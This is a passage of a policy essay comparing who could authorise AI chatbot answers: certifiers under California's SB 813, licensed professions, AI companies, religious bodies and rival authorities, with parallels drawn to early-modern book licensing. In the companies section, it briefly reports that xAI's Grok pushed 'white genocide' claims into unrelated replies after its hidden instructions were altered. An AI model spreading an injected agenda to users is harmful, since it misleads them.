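California's SB 813 began as a plan to have private bodies certify AI systems. Three versions of the bill gave a certificate very different legal weight, which would matter if, for example, a certified chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice and the family sued.

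| Version | What the certificate or audit would do in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Protect the developer from the suit |
| May 2025 | Make the court presume that the developer took reasonable care, unless the family proved otherwise |
| As signed, September 2026 | Count as relevant evidence that does not decide the case |

The first two rows come from legislative analyses, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) and the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The original plan gave companies a strong incentive to seek certification, but also an incentive to look for the most lenient certifier. The final law removed most of both incentives.

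The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. Developers do not have to hire these organizations. The agency must also state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. Publishers of Catholic books try to make the same point in the note beside the imprimatur. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

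The verifiers will assess risks and the methods for measuring them, and the law describes audits that check whether a company complies with state law. Neither task requires an opinion on a religious or political question, so private verifiers are better suited to judging whether a company tests its drug advice properly than to judging what its chatbot tells people about God.

Supporters want specialists who are independent of both politicians and developers. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, the bill's sponsor argued that California had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to accounting firms.

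The comparison also shows the main risk, that verifiers will go easy on the companies that pay them. Arthur Andersen earned large fees from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts for years before Enron collapsed in 2001. SB 813 lets a verifier take payment from the company it assesses but forbids any payment that depends on the result. A verifier could still worry that a harsh report will lose it next year's work.

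The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* raised another objection to the 2025 version of the bill. The libertarian think tank warned against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify compliance. An approved list of verifiers can protect those on it from competition, as the Stationers' monopoly protected members of their company.

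### Professions

In 1559 Andrea Pasquale complained that monks had banned medical books without a physician present. Several American states have since taken the view that such decisions belong with licensed clinicians. Illinois's August 2025 law requires therapists to review AI treatment plans, forbids AI to conduct therapy with clients, and allows fines of up to $10,000 for each violation. The same year, Nevada barred companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. California passed a law prohibiting AI products from implying, through a title or phrase, that a licensed health professional is giving the advice.

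A profession has much of what the examiners of books lacked. It tests its members, works from evidence that others can check, and can take away a licence. Patients harmed by a therapist also know where to complain.

But professions also protect their income. When shops in North Carolina began whitening teeth more cheaply than dentists did, the state's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, ordered them to stop. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board was not exempt from antitrust law, because the state had not properly supervised it. A board of therapists deciding whether a chatbot may comfort lonely people would have a similar conflict of interest, particularly where people cannot afford a therapist.

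The Illinois law exempts religious counselling, so the state does not decide what counts as sound pastoral advice. It also exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. These limits are sensible, but they leave a gap, because someone can use a general chatbot as a therapist even if its maker does not offer it as one.

### The companies themselves

AI companies already decide how their models treat disputed questions, and some publish their instructions. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* instructs the company's models to describe the significant views on a disputed subject fairly, give weight to the evidence for each, and have no agenda of their own. Where there is near-universal moral agreement, as on slavery, they should answer plainly. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks it to be even-handed on political questions and, by default, not to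 volunteer opinions on them.

Developers use these documents to write and grade examples during training, not to filter each answer. This makes answers of the desired kind more likely, but a model can still depart from the documents. Publishing them lets outsiders notice when it does and criticize the rules themselves. Readers could not criticize the rule behind a Roman ban that came without reasons.

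The best argument for leaving the decision with companies is that they know their systems and can correct them within hours, and that a dissatisfied user can switch to a rival. They have also agreed to some outside scrutiny. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump announced an accord with AI company leaders that provides for internal and external reviews, although it covers AI development, not the content of answers.

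The main risk of letting companies decide which answers are approved is that they are accountable to their owners and can change the rules whenever they like. Their published documents may also omit important instructions. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's hidden instructions without authorization, and it then began publishing those instructions.

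A document's content also depends on who writes it. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The resulting constitution shared only about half its ideas with the one Anthropic's staff had written. A model trained on the public's version did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on the staff's version, and it showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. So the company's rules were not the only workable ones. But a vote among Americans is no better than a company's staff at showing what users in Lagos or Jakarta would accept.

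### Religious bodies

A church has the clearest claim to judge answers about its own teaching, and its members accept its authority by belonging to it. Matthew Harvey Sanders, the founder of Magisterium AI, says in his interview with Shiner that AI infrastructure "always carries a worldview", so a church that teaches through a company's system also takes on some of the company's assumptions.

Many religions have no office that could speak for all their members. Sunni Muslims, for example, have no equivalent of the pope, and Sunni law has four main schools. The Hanafi school generally forbids eating squid, while the others generally allow it. If a Hanafi council certified a chatbot's answers on food, its seal would mislead most other Sunnis unless the seal named the school. Jewish communities solved a similar problem by printing the approving rabbis' names in the book, so readers could decide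 whether to accept those rabbis' authority.

### One accountable authority or several rivals

People who favour public authorization argue that a chatbot cannot avoid taking a position. If someone asks whether a fetus is a person, the model has to give one view, give several, or decline, and somebody's choices in training made one of these the most likely. They conclude that a few companies already have authority over answers, and that opening this authority to public rules, complaints and elections would make it safer without creating any new power.

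Their opponents accept most of this but do not want to move the power to one official body. Li and colleagues argue for *polycentric* oversight, in which several independent bodies make the decisions. They worry about a "consensus illusion", in which a model presents one view as though nearly everyone held it. A single approved standard could produce the same illusion in every model.

History gives the second side some support. An author banned in Paris might be printed in Lyon, and French readers got forbidden books from Neuchâtel. But rival authorities helped because their bans stopped at borders. Where an authority could copy its neighbour's bans, they accumulated, as when the Munich Index of 1582 reproduced the Roman list and added more authors.

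Suppose ten governments each forbid two of a hundred subjects, with no overlap. Ten printers, each working under one government, lose two subjects apiece, and a determined reader can still find all hundred. A company that sells one model in all ten countries has to drop twenty, unless it pays to maintain separate versions. American officials seem to expect one country's restrictions to affect models sold in others, because OMB lets agencies ask whether a vendor has altered a model to comply with another government's rules.

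If the same ten bodies could only award seals to models they recommend, a company could ignore nine of them and still sell its model. Rival authorities therefore protect readers when they award seals, but can make things worse when they impose bans. The argument for several authorities is strongest for voluntary certification on disputed subjects. It is weak for drug doses, where three competing seals on three different doses would be dangerous and one accountable list is better.

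### Safeguards for whoever decides

Any of these bodies could work under limits on its power. The table compares five such limits in the old systems and in the two American schemes.

| Safeguard | Early-modern licensing | Federal purchasing rules | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Rome's ten rules and England's Act, both with undefined terms | Yes, but officials may add other factors | Yes, for choosing verifiers |
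| Reasons for a refusal | None in the Roman Index | Vendors learn the fault before termination | Not required of verifiers |
| Appeal | Usually a petition to the authority that imposed the ban | Vendors can take contract disputes to an independent board or a court; users cannot | None set out in the law |
| Expiry | In England's Act, not in the Index | OMB's guidance ends in December 2027 unless extended; the order has no end date | None |
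| Competing examiners | Rivals existed, but in separate territories | Each agency judges for itself | Developers may choose among verifiers |

Above all, the old licensing systems lacked stated reasons for their decisions and an independent appeal. Popes knew this. In 1753 Benedict XIV instructed the Roman censors to read the whole book and get a second opinion before banning it, and urged them to let Catholic authors of good reputation defend themselves. But he left that hearing to the censors' discretion, and in 1963 Cardinal Frings was still complaining that authors were not being heard.

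An AI authority affects individuals and other organizations as well as companies, so an appeal open only to vendors would exclude many of them. A Muslim organization that thought a certified chatbot misrepresented its teaching would have no standing under a purchasing contract, nor would a user whose questions the model had begun to refuse. The 2025 order expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

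Like England's Act, the 2025 version of SB 813 had an expiry rule, which would have limited certifiers to three-year terms, according to the Reason Foundation. The signed law instead requires the agency to review its criteria regularly, and an agency can more easily neglect a review than let a verifier's authority expire.

Competition among certifiers needs a safeguard because a developer that fails with one can quietly try another. SB 813 does not require developers to disclose an earlier failure. Catholic authors who are refused by one bishop must disclose the refusal when they apply to another, and California could adopt the same rule for its verifiers before 2028.
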